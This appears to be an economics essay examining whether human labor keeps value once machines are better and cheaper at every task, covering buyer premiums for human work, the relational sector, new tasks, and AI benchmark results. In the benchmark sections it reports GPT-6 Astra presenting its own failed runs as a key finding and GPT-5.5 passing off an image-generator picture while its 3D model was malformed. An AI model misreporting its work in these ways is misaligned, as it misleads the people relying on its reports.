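Thompson and colleagues find it hard to imagine compute replacing athletes, because people value sport for its human struggle, achievement and connection. Chess shows that this kind of demand can survive long after machines become better. In *What will remain for people to do*, the economist Daniel Susskind recalls that Garry Kasparov, who lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, had wondered whether people would still play chess once a machine was world champion. Kasparov then hoped that a person working with a machine would beat a machine alone, but it is no longer clear that the person adds anything. People still kept watching people play, and at the end of 2022 the New York Times reported that chess hadn't been so popular since 1972.

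Whether this contradicts uniform dominance depends on how we describe the task. The premise is false by definition if the task is to win a tournament for human players, because no machine can do that. But a machine might do better if the task is to give a chess fan an enjoyable evening. Anyone who defends the premise has to choose the second description, which makes the premise a claim about what people will want as well as what machines can do.

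Restrepo accepts that therapists' empathy may be impossible to copy, but assumes that enough compute makes up for it, because "quantity has a quality all its own". He imagines an AI system that works as well as the world's best therapists, knows the patient perfectly, is available at any hour and never gets tired. He doubts that patients would still insist on a human therapist, or that parents would refuse superhuman medical care for a sick child because it lacked the human touch.

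The sick child is the easier case, because the parents want a cure. Some people see a therapist partly so that another person will understand them, and more compute doesn't provide that. Restrepo's assumption also leaves room for well-paid work, since the extra compute costs money. Suppose an AI system can match a therapist's results for $1 an hour, but patients prefer the therapist unless the system uses 80 times as much compute. The ceiling on the therapist's wage is then $80 an hour instead of $1, before non-wage costs. If Thompson and colleagues are right, no amount of compute is enough to replace an athlete, so the athlete's wage has no such ceiling.

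### What buyers pay for a human maker

In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for creative work by a person than for AI-generated work. Their answers didn't commit them to paying, and experiments with real money have had mixed results.

In *What will be scarce?* (2026), Imas describes an experiment he ran with Graelin Mandel in which people bid for art prints. Being the only copy, instead of one of many, raised the value of a human-made print by 44% and that of an AI-made print by 21%. Imas thinks that AI involvement makes a work feel easy to reproduce, however few copies exist. The essay doesn't give the number of participants. Imas later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the number of copies made no difference to the value of AI prints, which conflicts with the 21% in the essay.

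Both percentages measure how much scarcity adds to a print's value, not how much more people would pay for human work. Suppose a print that is one of many sells for $50, whether a person or AI made it. The only copy of a print would then sell for $72 if a person made it and $60.50 if AI did. The human-made print would be worth 19% more, but only if no other copies existed.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, found no premium for human work. Their market for simple computer games had 1,025 participants. In the first study, 296 people designed games by giving instructions to an AI coding agent, then said how much of their own money they would pay to play someone else's game for at least a minute. An AI model also designed games using the same coding agent, but it worked from a single prompt and could not test them. Buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games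 and 37 cents for the human ones. In the other two studies, the human designers were 180 professionals, such as game developers and graphic designers. The 549 new buyers still valued the AI's games more.

The researchers told only some of the buyers whether a person or an AI had designed each game. Buyers who didn't know offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games than for the human designers' games, and buyers who did know offered 6.0 cents more. That 0.8-cent difference could easily be due to chance. Knowing that their money would go to the human designer also made no difference to buyers. The designers had expected to beat the AI, amateurs by 9 cents on average and professionals by 17 cents.

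This is good evidence that a "made by a person" label does little for an ordinary product from a stranger, but much weaker evidence about teaching or nursing, where the customer meets the worker. The human designers also relied on AI to write their code, so buyers were comparing games with a little human involvement to games with none. Conlon and Schwardmann say that familiarity between makers and buyers might have an effect that labels don't. They also say it is unclear how far their results apply to markets with superstars, such as music and books.

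### What richer customers want

Imas's main argument is about how spending changes as people get richer. In 1900 about 40% of American workers farmed, and now less than 2% do. People eat more than they did then, but they spend a smaller share of their income on food and a larger share on services. Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, whom Imas cites, attribute over 75% of such shifts to rising incomes and the rest to changes in relative prices.

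If AI makes most products cheap, people will in effect be richer. Imas expects them to spend more in the *relational sector*, the goods and services that people value partly because of who provides them. It includes the work of teachers, nurses, therapists, childcare workers, clergy and tailors. Rich households already spend a larger share of their budgets on some services of this kind. In 2022 the top fifth of American households by income spent about 4.3 times as much overall as the bottom fifth, and the ratio was much larger for eating out, entertainment and education.

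People may also want some things more because others can't have them. In experiments by Imas and Kristof Madarasz, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product after learning that a random group of others would be unable to get it. Imas argues that this desire is hard to satisfy because it depends on comparison with others. But the desire for exclusivity doesn't by itself favor human work, since other things, such as beach houses, are exclusive too.

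Imas opens with the example of Starbucks, which automated more and more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake and is now hiring more baristas for each store. Its chief executive said that handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats led more customers to stay. Machines could supply the cups and seats, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the baristas.

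Imas claims that spending will move toward the relational sector and that this will keep labor's share of income well above zero, though not necessarily at its current level.

### Why the share could still approach zero

Trammell argues in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) that labor's share will probably approach zero anyway. But he begins with a case where it does the opposite. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

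*10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))*

where *K* is the amount of machine-made goods they have and *L* is the amount of human services. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services only 1, so this person isn't especially fond of human services. The table shows what happens if *L* stays at 1 and machines make more and more. Prices are proportional to the satisfaction that one more unit would bring.

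| Machine-made goods | Satisfaction from one more machine-made good | Satisfaction from one more human service | Share of spending on human services |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 0.37 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 0.37 | 99% |

Machine-made goods become so plentiful that they are nearly worthless, and almost all spending goes to people.

Trammell doubts this outcome mainly because machines won't just make more of the same goods. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Today people spend almost nothing on singers, mostly because they have new things to buy, such as cars and smartphones. Similarly, the original Coca-Cola's share of American soda sales has fallen from over 50% in 1940 to under 20%. Other companies couldn't sell the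 same drink, but they kept inventing different ones. Superintelligent machines could invent new products much faster than people have.

Customers' limited time could be a more serious problem for human workers. Suppose a concert gives someone 1 unit of enjoyment in an evening and the best machine-made entertainment gives 0.8. That person will pay for a concert ticket. If the machine-made entertainment improves to 1.5, they will stay at home even if the concert is free. Trammell similarly says that people who prefer driverless Waymo taxis wouldn't take an Uber even if it were free. This is one way people could fail to find work at any positive wage, because customers would rather spend their time on something else.

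Some human work avoids this problem. A hand-sewn coat takes no more time to wear than a machine-made one, although Trammell notes that it takes up room in the wardrobe. A person could also add a small touch to a machine-made product, so that the customer gives up nothing, but Trammell doubts that many people would care about a sweater with a single human stitch.

People could also spend the money on other things. Land and historical artifacts will stay scarce, and people may keep paying for machines that help them win lawsuits or wars. Some rich people might always want more machines. Patel mentions that Mark Zuckerberg hires martial arts instructors and dancers but leaves most of his wealth in Meta, where it pays for data centers. Trammell argues that people like this save more, so they will own a growing share of everything, and their tastes will matter most. Imas replies that rich industrialists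 have often ended up building libraries because they wanted other people to admire them.

### What Imas and Trammell disagree about

The two economists debated this in the comments on Imas's essay. Trammell pointed out that since the Dark Ages, the rich have probably spent a larger share of their money on human-made goods than the poor have. People are now hundreds of times richer, yet they spend almost none of their money on human performers. He concluded that what billionaires buy today is a poor guide to what everyone will buy once they are that rich, because new products will exist by then.

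Imas answered that performers are the wrong example. In the conversation with Patel, he described a doctor who spends much of the day on insurance forms and phone calls. Machines could take over every task except telling patients their diagnosis and supporting them. If patients will pay more for a person to do that, the doctor still has a job, and Imas counts it as part of the relational sector. His essay says that broader categories such as care, education and hospitality employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. He also objected that today's rich still spend heavily on human work even though they can choose cheap automated goods over handmade ones, a choice medieval lords didn't have.

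Trammell granted that if medicine and coffee shops are partly relational, spending on such work may have risen over time and could keep rising. He still thought billionaires' habits were weak evidence about the future. Imas admitted that the essay had overstated the difference between their questions.

They still disagree about how much of nurses', teachers' and waiters' pay is for being human, and about whether spending will shift to new machine-made products faster than rising incomes shift it to work done by people. Both cite research by Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer households spend relatively more on labor-intensive goods, but that new technology has still reduced labor's share of American income. This supports Trammell's prediction that labor's share will fall, but it doesn't show that the share will fall to zero.

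The 50 million figure is a generous estimate of demand for human contact. It includes everyone who works in those fields, but customers want much of their work, such as changing beds or marking homework, done well, whether by a person or a machine. The growth of health care and education isn't good evidence of demand for human contact either, because machines haven't been able to do most of this work. Imas wants researchers to ask people what they would pay for the same service with and without a person at each step, and says nobody has collected this data yet.

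### New kinds of work

Imas notes that six in ten of today's jobs didn't exist in 1940. The best-known model of how new work appears is Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018). It orders tasks from oldest to newest and assumes that people have a comparative advantage in the newer ones. Automation moves older tasks from people to machines, while innovation creates new ones for people.

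Automation and the creation of new tasks can balance. When automation makes labor cheaper, automating further becomes less profitable and inventing tasks for people becomes more profitable, so people's share of the work stops falling. In a 2019 article that Smith quotes in Noahpinion, Acemoglu and Restrepo write that new tasks have historically offset the effect of automation. Hendrickson also considers whether lower wages would lead firms to create new work.

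The balance isn't guaranteed even in the 2018 model, where firms automate everything if capital is cheap enough relative to wages in the long run. History is also weak evidence about uniform dominance, because in the past people could do a new task before anyone had built a machine for it. Uniform dominance covers future tasks too, so machines would do each new task better and more cheaply from the first day.

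New tasks could still raise wages in that situation. In the earlier example, the most a firm would pay anyone was $12 an hour, for repairing boilers, because a machine could do an hour of a person's work for $12. Now suppose someone invents a task in which a machine needs $30 to do the same amount of work as a person does in an hour. The machine is still better at this task, but by a smaller margin, so a firm would pay a person up to $30 an hour, before subtracting non-wage costs. The new-tasks reply is then a version of comparative advantage, and it works only if new tasks keep appearing in which the machines' lead is unusually small.

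There is no obvious reason why new tasks would go to people. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that people have the advantage in new tasks, which is plausible if it takes years to design a machine for each one. An AI system that learns any task as soon as it appears would remove that delay. Machines would probably also invent most of the new tasks, and low wages would encourage the invention of tasks for people only if people were cheaper to use than more machines. Trammell adds that a human body and mind can produce only a limited range of new performances, while what superintelligent machines could make is almost unlimited.

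New work doesn't always pay as well as the old. Imas told Patel that automation took about 20 years, from 1920 to 1940, to replace telephone operators, and that the operators found other work at lower salaries.

Machines are least likely to take over the new tasks that customers want a person to do. *Don't write off human labor yet* reports that the economists Anton Korinek and Megan Juelfs call this work "nostalgic" and expect it to be the only kind left. Customers may pay for kinds of human performance and companionship that nobody has imagined yet, but the number of jobs will depend on how much they want to spend on people.

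### Jobs that the law keeps for people

Legal requirements give firms a reason to hire people regardless of productivity or customers' tastes. Imas expects licensing and other rules to keep people in some jobs, such as legal work, even where customers don't value human involvement for its own sake. Governments also reserve jobs such as judge, juror and legislator for people. Susskind argues that people may want a person to do certain tasks for moral reasons, even if a machine would produce better outcomes.

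When the law requires a person to do a job, the cost of a machine doesn't cap the wage. Pay depends instead on how many people the law allows to compete for the job. Suppose a law requires a human passenger in each of a million driverless trucks. If any adult can do the job, competition will push pay down to the lowest wage that a million people will accept. If only 900,000 people have the necessary license, they can ask for much more, up to the point where trucking companies take trucks off the road.

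Protected jobs last only as long as the law that protects them. If the passengers each earn $40,000 a year and do nothing useful, the law costs trucking companies and their customers $40 billion a year. The companies and customers would have a strong incentive to campaign against the law, as the passengers would to defend it. Competition from countries without such a law could also make it harder to keep.

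Trammell told Patel that all these rules seem "transitional" to him, including the ones about judges, jurors and legislators. He pointed out that people have changed how they organize politics many times since they lived in hunter-gatherer bands, and he expects more efficient AI-run systems to outcompete the others. But voters care about more than efficiency, and they might keep human judges and legislators for a long time because they don't want to hand over power, although few people hold these jobs.

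### How many jobs, and at what pay

We can roughly estimate how much work the demand for people could support in the United States, assuming a national income of $30 trillion a year, a workforce of 170 million and a salary of $60,000. Trammell puts wages in arts, entertainment and recreation at just under 0.6% of national income, or about $180 billion, which is enough for 3 million jobs. At the other extreme, paying all 50 million workers in Imas's broader categories would cost $3 trillion, or 10% of national income. If customers insisted on a person in only a fifth of those jobs, the cost would be 2% of national income.

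| Share of national income spent on wages for such work | Jobs at $60,000 a year | Pay if the whole workforce shared the money | Jobs at $60,000 if income grows tenfold | Pay if the whole workforce shared the money and income grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 3 million | $1,100 | 30 million | $11,000 |
| 2% | 10 million | $3,500 | 100 million | $35,000 |
| 10% | 50 million | $18,000 | Everyone | $180,000 |

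At today's level of income, even the largest of these shares would support well-paid jobs for less than a third of the workforce, or very low pay for everyone. If income grows tenfold and people keep spending the same share on human work, the middle estimate would be enough to employ everyone at $35,000 a year. But if Trammell is right, the share will fall as income grows. If it fell from 2% to 0.2% while income grew tenfold, there would still be only 10 million jobs at $60,000 a year.

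Pay might also be very unequal, because a singer can perform for millions of people at once, far more than a nurse can care for. Trammell warns that a few top entertainers could earn most of the income that goes to labor. Some people might accept low pay because they enjoy the work. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, 71.5% of designers were willing to pay for a personal link to their own game.

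We can also estimate the number of jobs from customers' time. If each of about 340 million Americans spent an hour a day alone with a paid teacher, carer or companion, that would create about 60 million full-time jobs. In groups of 20, the same hours would create only about 3 million. If only the richest 1% could afford the daily hour alone, it would create about 600,000. The rich could also hire more people whose work doesn't take up their employer's time, such as gardeners and tailors. But one-to-one work could employ a large part of the workforce only if most people could afford it.

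## How close machines are to being better and cheaper at everything

As of late 2026, machines are not better and cheaper than people at every task. Demand for human work would matter most if they were. AI systems beat leading experts at some well-defined problems for a tiny fraction of the cost, but they still fail at most of the freelance projects that researchers have given them. The best tests also cover only work that people do on a computer.

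### Problems with a clear answer

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, on subjects from fluid flow to black holes. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less, and specialists in neighboring areas would need considerably longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with internet access but no hints, got 49 right for $116, or $2.33 per problem. The researchers first marked several more of its answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the human solutions.

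If an expert takes eight hours to solve such a problem, the wage ceiling is 29 cents an hour. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a weaker model that anyone can download, solved 27 of the problems for only $37.

Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems, because known methods are enough to solve them. Physicists also have to decide which questions are worth asking, and find an easier one when a calculation proves too hard. In the researchers' experience, AI is worse at both, although they say they can't quantify this. They wrote in October that AI agents hadn't yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. By mid-November, Mowshowitz (2026) was reporting in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that a new Anthropic model had solved two open problems in the field.

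People might expect to keep the job of deciding what to try next in research. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this skill on eight problems in AI research, such as choosing training data. The person or model being tested designs the experiments and interprets the results, while a separate AI system writes all the code. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours on one H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

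Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, meaning it needed less than half as much chip time to reach the same result. The ratio is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts'. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results has doubled about every 15 months.

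This is a problem for the argument from comparative advantage. Smith's version assumes that people don't use compute when they work, so hiring a person frees compute for other uses. But designing AI experiments takes a lot of compute, and the people in this test used more than the best machine did.

Suppose a laboratory rents 1,000 chips at $2.50 an hour each, and an AI system finishes a project in 10 hours. A person who needs 2.3 times as long adds 13 hours of chip time, which costs $32,500. The laboratory is better off without that person even if they work for free, and a higher price for compute makes them an even worse choice. (The test used a single chip, so the ratio could be different at this scale.)

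People still did some things better. The strongest experts measured how much their results varied by chance before trusting a small improvement, while Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. The problems came with a quick, reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method for four of the problems, two models became roughly half as efficient, although four problems are too few to be sure of the effect.

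They also looked for new ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions and found no component that wasn't already in the literature. They found none in the experts' submissions either. Most of the experts' submissions combined methods that other people had published, as did many of the models' submissions.

### Paid work

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests AI on 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, such as floor plans, animated advertisements and 3D models of jewelry. Half of the projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the average price was $633. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

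The best AI agent succeeded at 2.5% of projects when the index was new. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 15.8% about eight months later, in July 2026. Anthropic has since released two newer versions of Fable, so the current figure is probably higher.

A low success rate makes AI more expensive than it looks. Suppose a client tries the AI first and hires a freelancer if it fails. If the AI succeeds equally often at cheap and expensive projects, each attempt saves an average of $100 in freelancer fees (15.8% of $633). So an attempt is worth making only if it costs less than $100, including the client's time to check the result. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project, although it didn't usually reach the limit. With a 90% success rate, an attempt would be worth making at any cost up to $570.

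Checking the work is also hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on the work of older AI models. The judge then accepted 17.9% of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 was supposed to build a 3D model of a bathroom and produce a realistic picture from it. The picture looked good, but it came from an image generator, and the 3D model was badly malformed. A judge that can't use the 3D software properly will miss this.

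Epoch AI ran a similar test on its own jobs, giving six models 11 tasks that resemble its employees' work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, October 23 issue). On average, the two best models met 65% of the requirements Epoch sets for its staff (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if an employee had submitted it.

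One of the mistakes would have been easy to miss. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models with an output limit that was too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the two newest models also fell short of Epoch's standard.

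Epoch's average slightly understates what AI can do, because Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from the test once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. But tests like these can make AI look closer to replacing people than it is. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even high scores wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole profession.

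### The cost of the last few mistakes

Making a good AI system almost perfect can cost far more than making it good in the first place. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, a March 2026 paper by researchers at MIT and IBM, argues that firms will therefore often stop at partial automation, even in the long run.

In the paper's model, AI could in principle do a fraction *δ* of a task. At accuracy *a*, it saves a fraction *r(a)* of the labor in that part. If the labor for the whole task costs *W* and the AI costs *κ(a)*, the total is

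*cost = W × (1 − δ × r(a)) + κ(a)*

More accurate AI saves more labor, but each gain in accuracy costs more than the last because it takes more training data, more computing or a larger model.

Suppose a factory pays its inspectors $100,000 a year, and they spend 60% of their time looking for defects. AI could save 50%, 80%, 90% or all of that time, depending on its accuracy.

| Accuracy of the AI | Labor | AI | Total | Total if 20 factories share the AI's cost |
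|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 90% | $70,000 | $5,000 | $75,000 | $70,250 |
| 97% | $52,000 | $12,000 | $64,000 | $52,600 |
| 99% | $46,000 | $25,000 | $71,000 | $47,250 |
| 99.9% | $40,000 | $80,000 | $120,000 | $44,000 |

A factory with its own defect-detection system chooses 97% accuracy and still has people do a fifth of the inspection. Going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy would save it $6,000 in labor but cost another $55,000. If 20 factories can share one system, the most accurate version is the cheapest, and nobody has to look for defects.

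The researchers applied the model to 420 visual tasks and surveyed 3,778 workers and other experts about how accurately each task must be done. They estimate that individual firms could profitably automate about 11% of the labor in these tasks, measured by pay, and that most of the savings would come from partial automation. The share worth automating rises sharply if one system can serve the whole economy.

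The large AI companies already spread their costs across many customers. Someone who gives GPT-6 Astra a physics problem pays about $2.33, not the cost of training a physics model. Partial automation therefore looks most likely to last in specialized work where each firm needs its own system, and less likely to last where a general model is accurate enough.

The paper also doesn't count any benefit from AI doing better work than a person. Its reason is that AI as good as a person will become worth building before better AI does. That may be true, but the interval could be short. In *TasteVal*, Opus 4.8 was 0.84 times as efficient as the best experts and Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient. At the recent rate of improvement, getting from one to the other takes less than five months.

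The 2024 computer-vision study that Thompson and colleagues cite, by Maja Svanberg and four co-authors, makes human labor look safer. It found that people would stay cheaper at many tasks for decades even if the cost of AI halved every year. At that rate, AI that costs 1,000 times as much as a person at some task would take ten years to become competitive.

The cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell much faster than that between 2022 and 2024. If the cost of automation fell that fast, the same task would become cheap enough to automate in about two and a half years. But a vision system for one factory can need special data, cameras and engineers, whose costs fall much more slowly. A firm avoids some of these costs if a general model can already interpret its images, so the estimate of decades now looks doubtful for many tasks.

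AI costs have continued to fall in 2026, even though renting AI chips became more expensive. Mowshowitz says Fable 5.2 is considerably cheaper than Fable 5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model takes about 40 minutes per task on a computer-use test, compared with about 75 minutes for an earlier, lower-scoring model. In the hiring rule, the price of compute rose, but so did the amount of work AI does with each unit.

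AI is also cheap in absolute terms. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra, at its highest setting, costs $7.09 per task in its coding tests, about what a programmer on $60 an hour earns in seven minutes, though it still fails many of the tasks. Easier work often doesn't need the most capable models. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks "already can't justify paying for Fable 5.2".

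### Work away from the computer

Being better and cheaper at every task is a much stricter standard than most claims about AI use. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. He uses AGI to mean AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He notes that this definition leaves out dealing with the physical world and other people, and therefore most actual jobs. The Remote Labor Index likewise excludes physical labor, direct contact with clients and work whose results take a long time to judge.

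The economist Jason Furman ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers from 2013 to 2017. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what his staff of 35 did. He thinks AI could do 95% of his first job there, as a junior staffer in the 1990s. The other 5% was accompanying the economist Joseph Stiglitz on trips.

Furman doesn't think AI could replace the council's chair, who spends most of their time in meetings, briefing the president and testifying to Congress. It's hard to tell how much of this is due to limits on what AI can do, because Congress might insist on questioning a person even if AI gave better answers.

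Driving is one physical job that machines already do for paying customers. The Irish Times' *The gig economy faces its AI apocalypse* (2026) quotes a warning from Uber that robotaxis could leave many drivers with less work in the long run, including people who rely on driving as a safety net. This would also affect people who lose office jobs, since they might otherwise turn to driving.

For most other physical work, a robot's price is a poor guide to whether it is cheaper than a person. A cleaning robot bought for $60,000 and used 4,000 hours a year for three years, for example, would cost $5 an hour. If it got stuck every two hours and someone on $30 an hour spent 15 minutes freeing it, that would add $3.75 an hour. If it also cleaned at a third of a person's speed, matching one hour of human work would cost more than $26. A short demonstration could make this robot look cheaper than a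 cleaner on $20 an hour, because viewers might never see it get stuck. Useful evidence would have to cover long periods of ordinary work and include how often people step in.

### From tasks to jobs

AI can speed up part of a job much more than it increases the final output. The researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to a September 2026 article from MIT Sloan.

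A bottleneck could explain the difference. If coding takes 36 of the 100 hours needed for a release, making it 2.8 times as fast cuts the total to 77 hours, which allows 30% more releases. Even instant coding would allow only 56% more, because the other 64 hours of work would remain. If machines could also do that work better and more cheaply, the bottleneck would disappear. The small increase in releases is therefore evidence of how much machines still can't do, and we can't infer much from it about what would happen if they could do everything.

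Freelancers in the occupations most exposed to AI have already lost some work. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of nearly 50,000 Upwork freelancers between January 2021 and March 2026. Demand in the most exposed categories fell by about 7%. Education, job history and ratings became less useful for predicting who would be hired, while hourly rates became more useful. Clients also moved toward cheaper freelancers.

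We'd expect this pattern if AI were lowering the wage ceiling, since clients have less reason to pay extra for skills that AI can supply. But it isn't proof, because clients with smaller budgets would also choose cheaper freelancers.

According to OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, the larger budgets for AI-related projects on Upwork may not offset this, because those projects also take more hours.

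The job losses that companies attribute to AI are still small relative to the whole economy. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas of more than 100,000 such cuts in the first half of 2026, or about 0.06% of an American workforce of 170 million. The count misses cuts at companies that don't mention AI, but it may include cuts that companies would have made anyway.

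Employment figures can't show what would happen if machines were better and cheaper at every task, because people are still better at many tasks. As with the consultant who wrote reports, people's work can become more valuable until machines are nearly as good as people at the last remaining task. So high employment and rising pay are possible whether machines are two years or fifty years away from being better and cheaper at everything.

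Mass layoffs wouldn't prove the argument right either, because the same people might still find jobs at lower wages.

### Forecasts of full automation

Most forecasts are about when AI will match or beat human experts, a narrower question than when it will be better and cheaper at everything. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gave some of the earliest dates in an update on November 10, 2026. The group put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

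Jaffe and Sherburn had already put their *TasteVal* results into one of the group's earlier models, which moved the model's median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call the calculation a naive extrapolation. It assumes that their single-chip results carry over to the largest laboratories and that the current trend continues.

The researcher Ege Erdil expects full automation to take longer. In a debate on November 27, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040, which is within the working life of someone who is now 40.

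David Autor told a Wall Street Journal panel in June 2026 that he doesn't foresee a world in which human judgment, moral reasoning, empathy and know-how "have no economic value", according to MIT News' *Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming?* His view contradicts the strongest version of the argument, that nobody would be worth hiring at any wage. But these skills could have some economic value and still earn people too little to live on.

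### What would show the premise coming true

The clearest sign that machines had become better than people at a task would be that adding a person no longer improved the result, or made it worse. At Epoch, for example, employees still improve the work that AI produces.

To show that machines are cheaper, AI companies could sell finished work at a fixed price and pay for any mistakes. That price would have to cover failed attempts and checking as well as the cost of running the model. If it were lower than the cost of paying a person the minimum wage to do the same work, AI would be cheaper than anyone a firm could legally employ for that kind of work.

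The hardest part of the premise to establish will be its breadth, because machines would have to succeed at every kind of work. Robots would have to work without help in unfamiliar houses and on building sites. Machines would also have to take on new tasks from the first day, before people had spent years doing them.

Even then, we would need to see what happened after wages fell. If people who had lost their jobs offered to work for half their old pay and firms hired them, machines had only been cheaper at the old wage. If firms turned them down at every legal wage, and customers wouldn't buy from them directly at any price, the case for the strongest conclusion would be much better. The price of compute would help explain the result. A steep rise would mean that machines had more valuable things to do. People would then be more likely to be the cheaper choice for the remaining work, as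 long as they didn't need much compute to do it.
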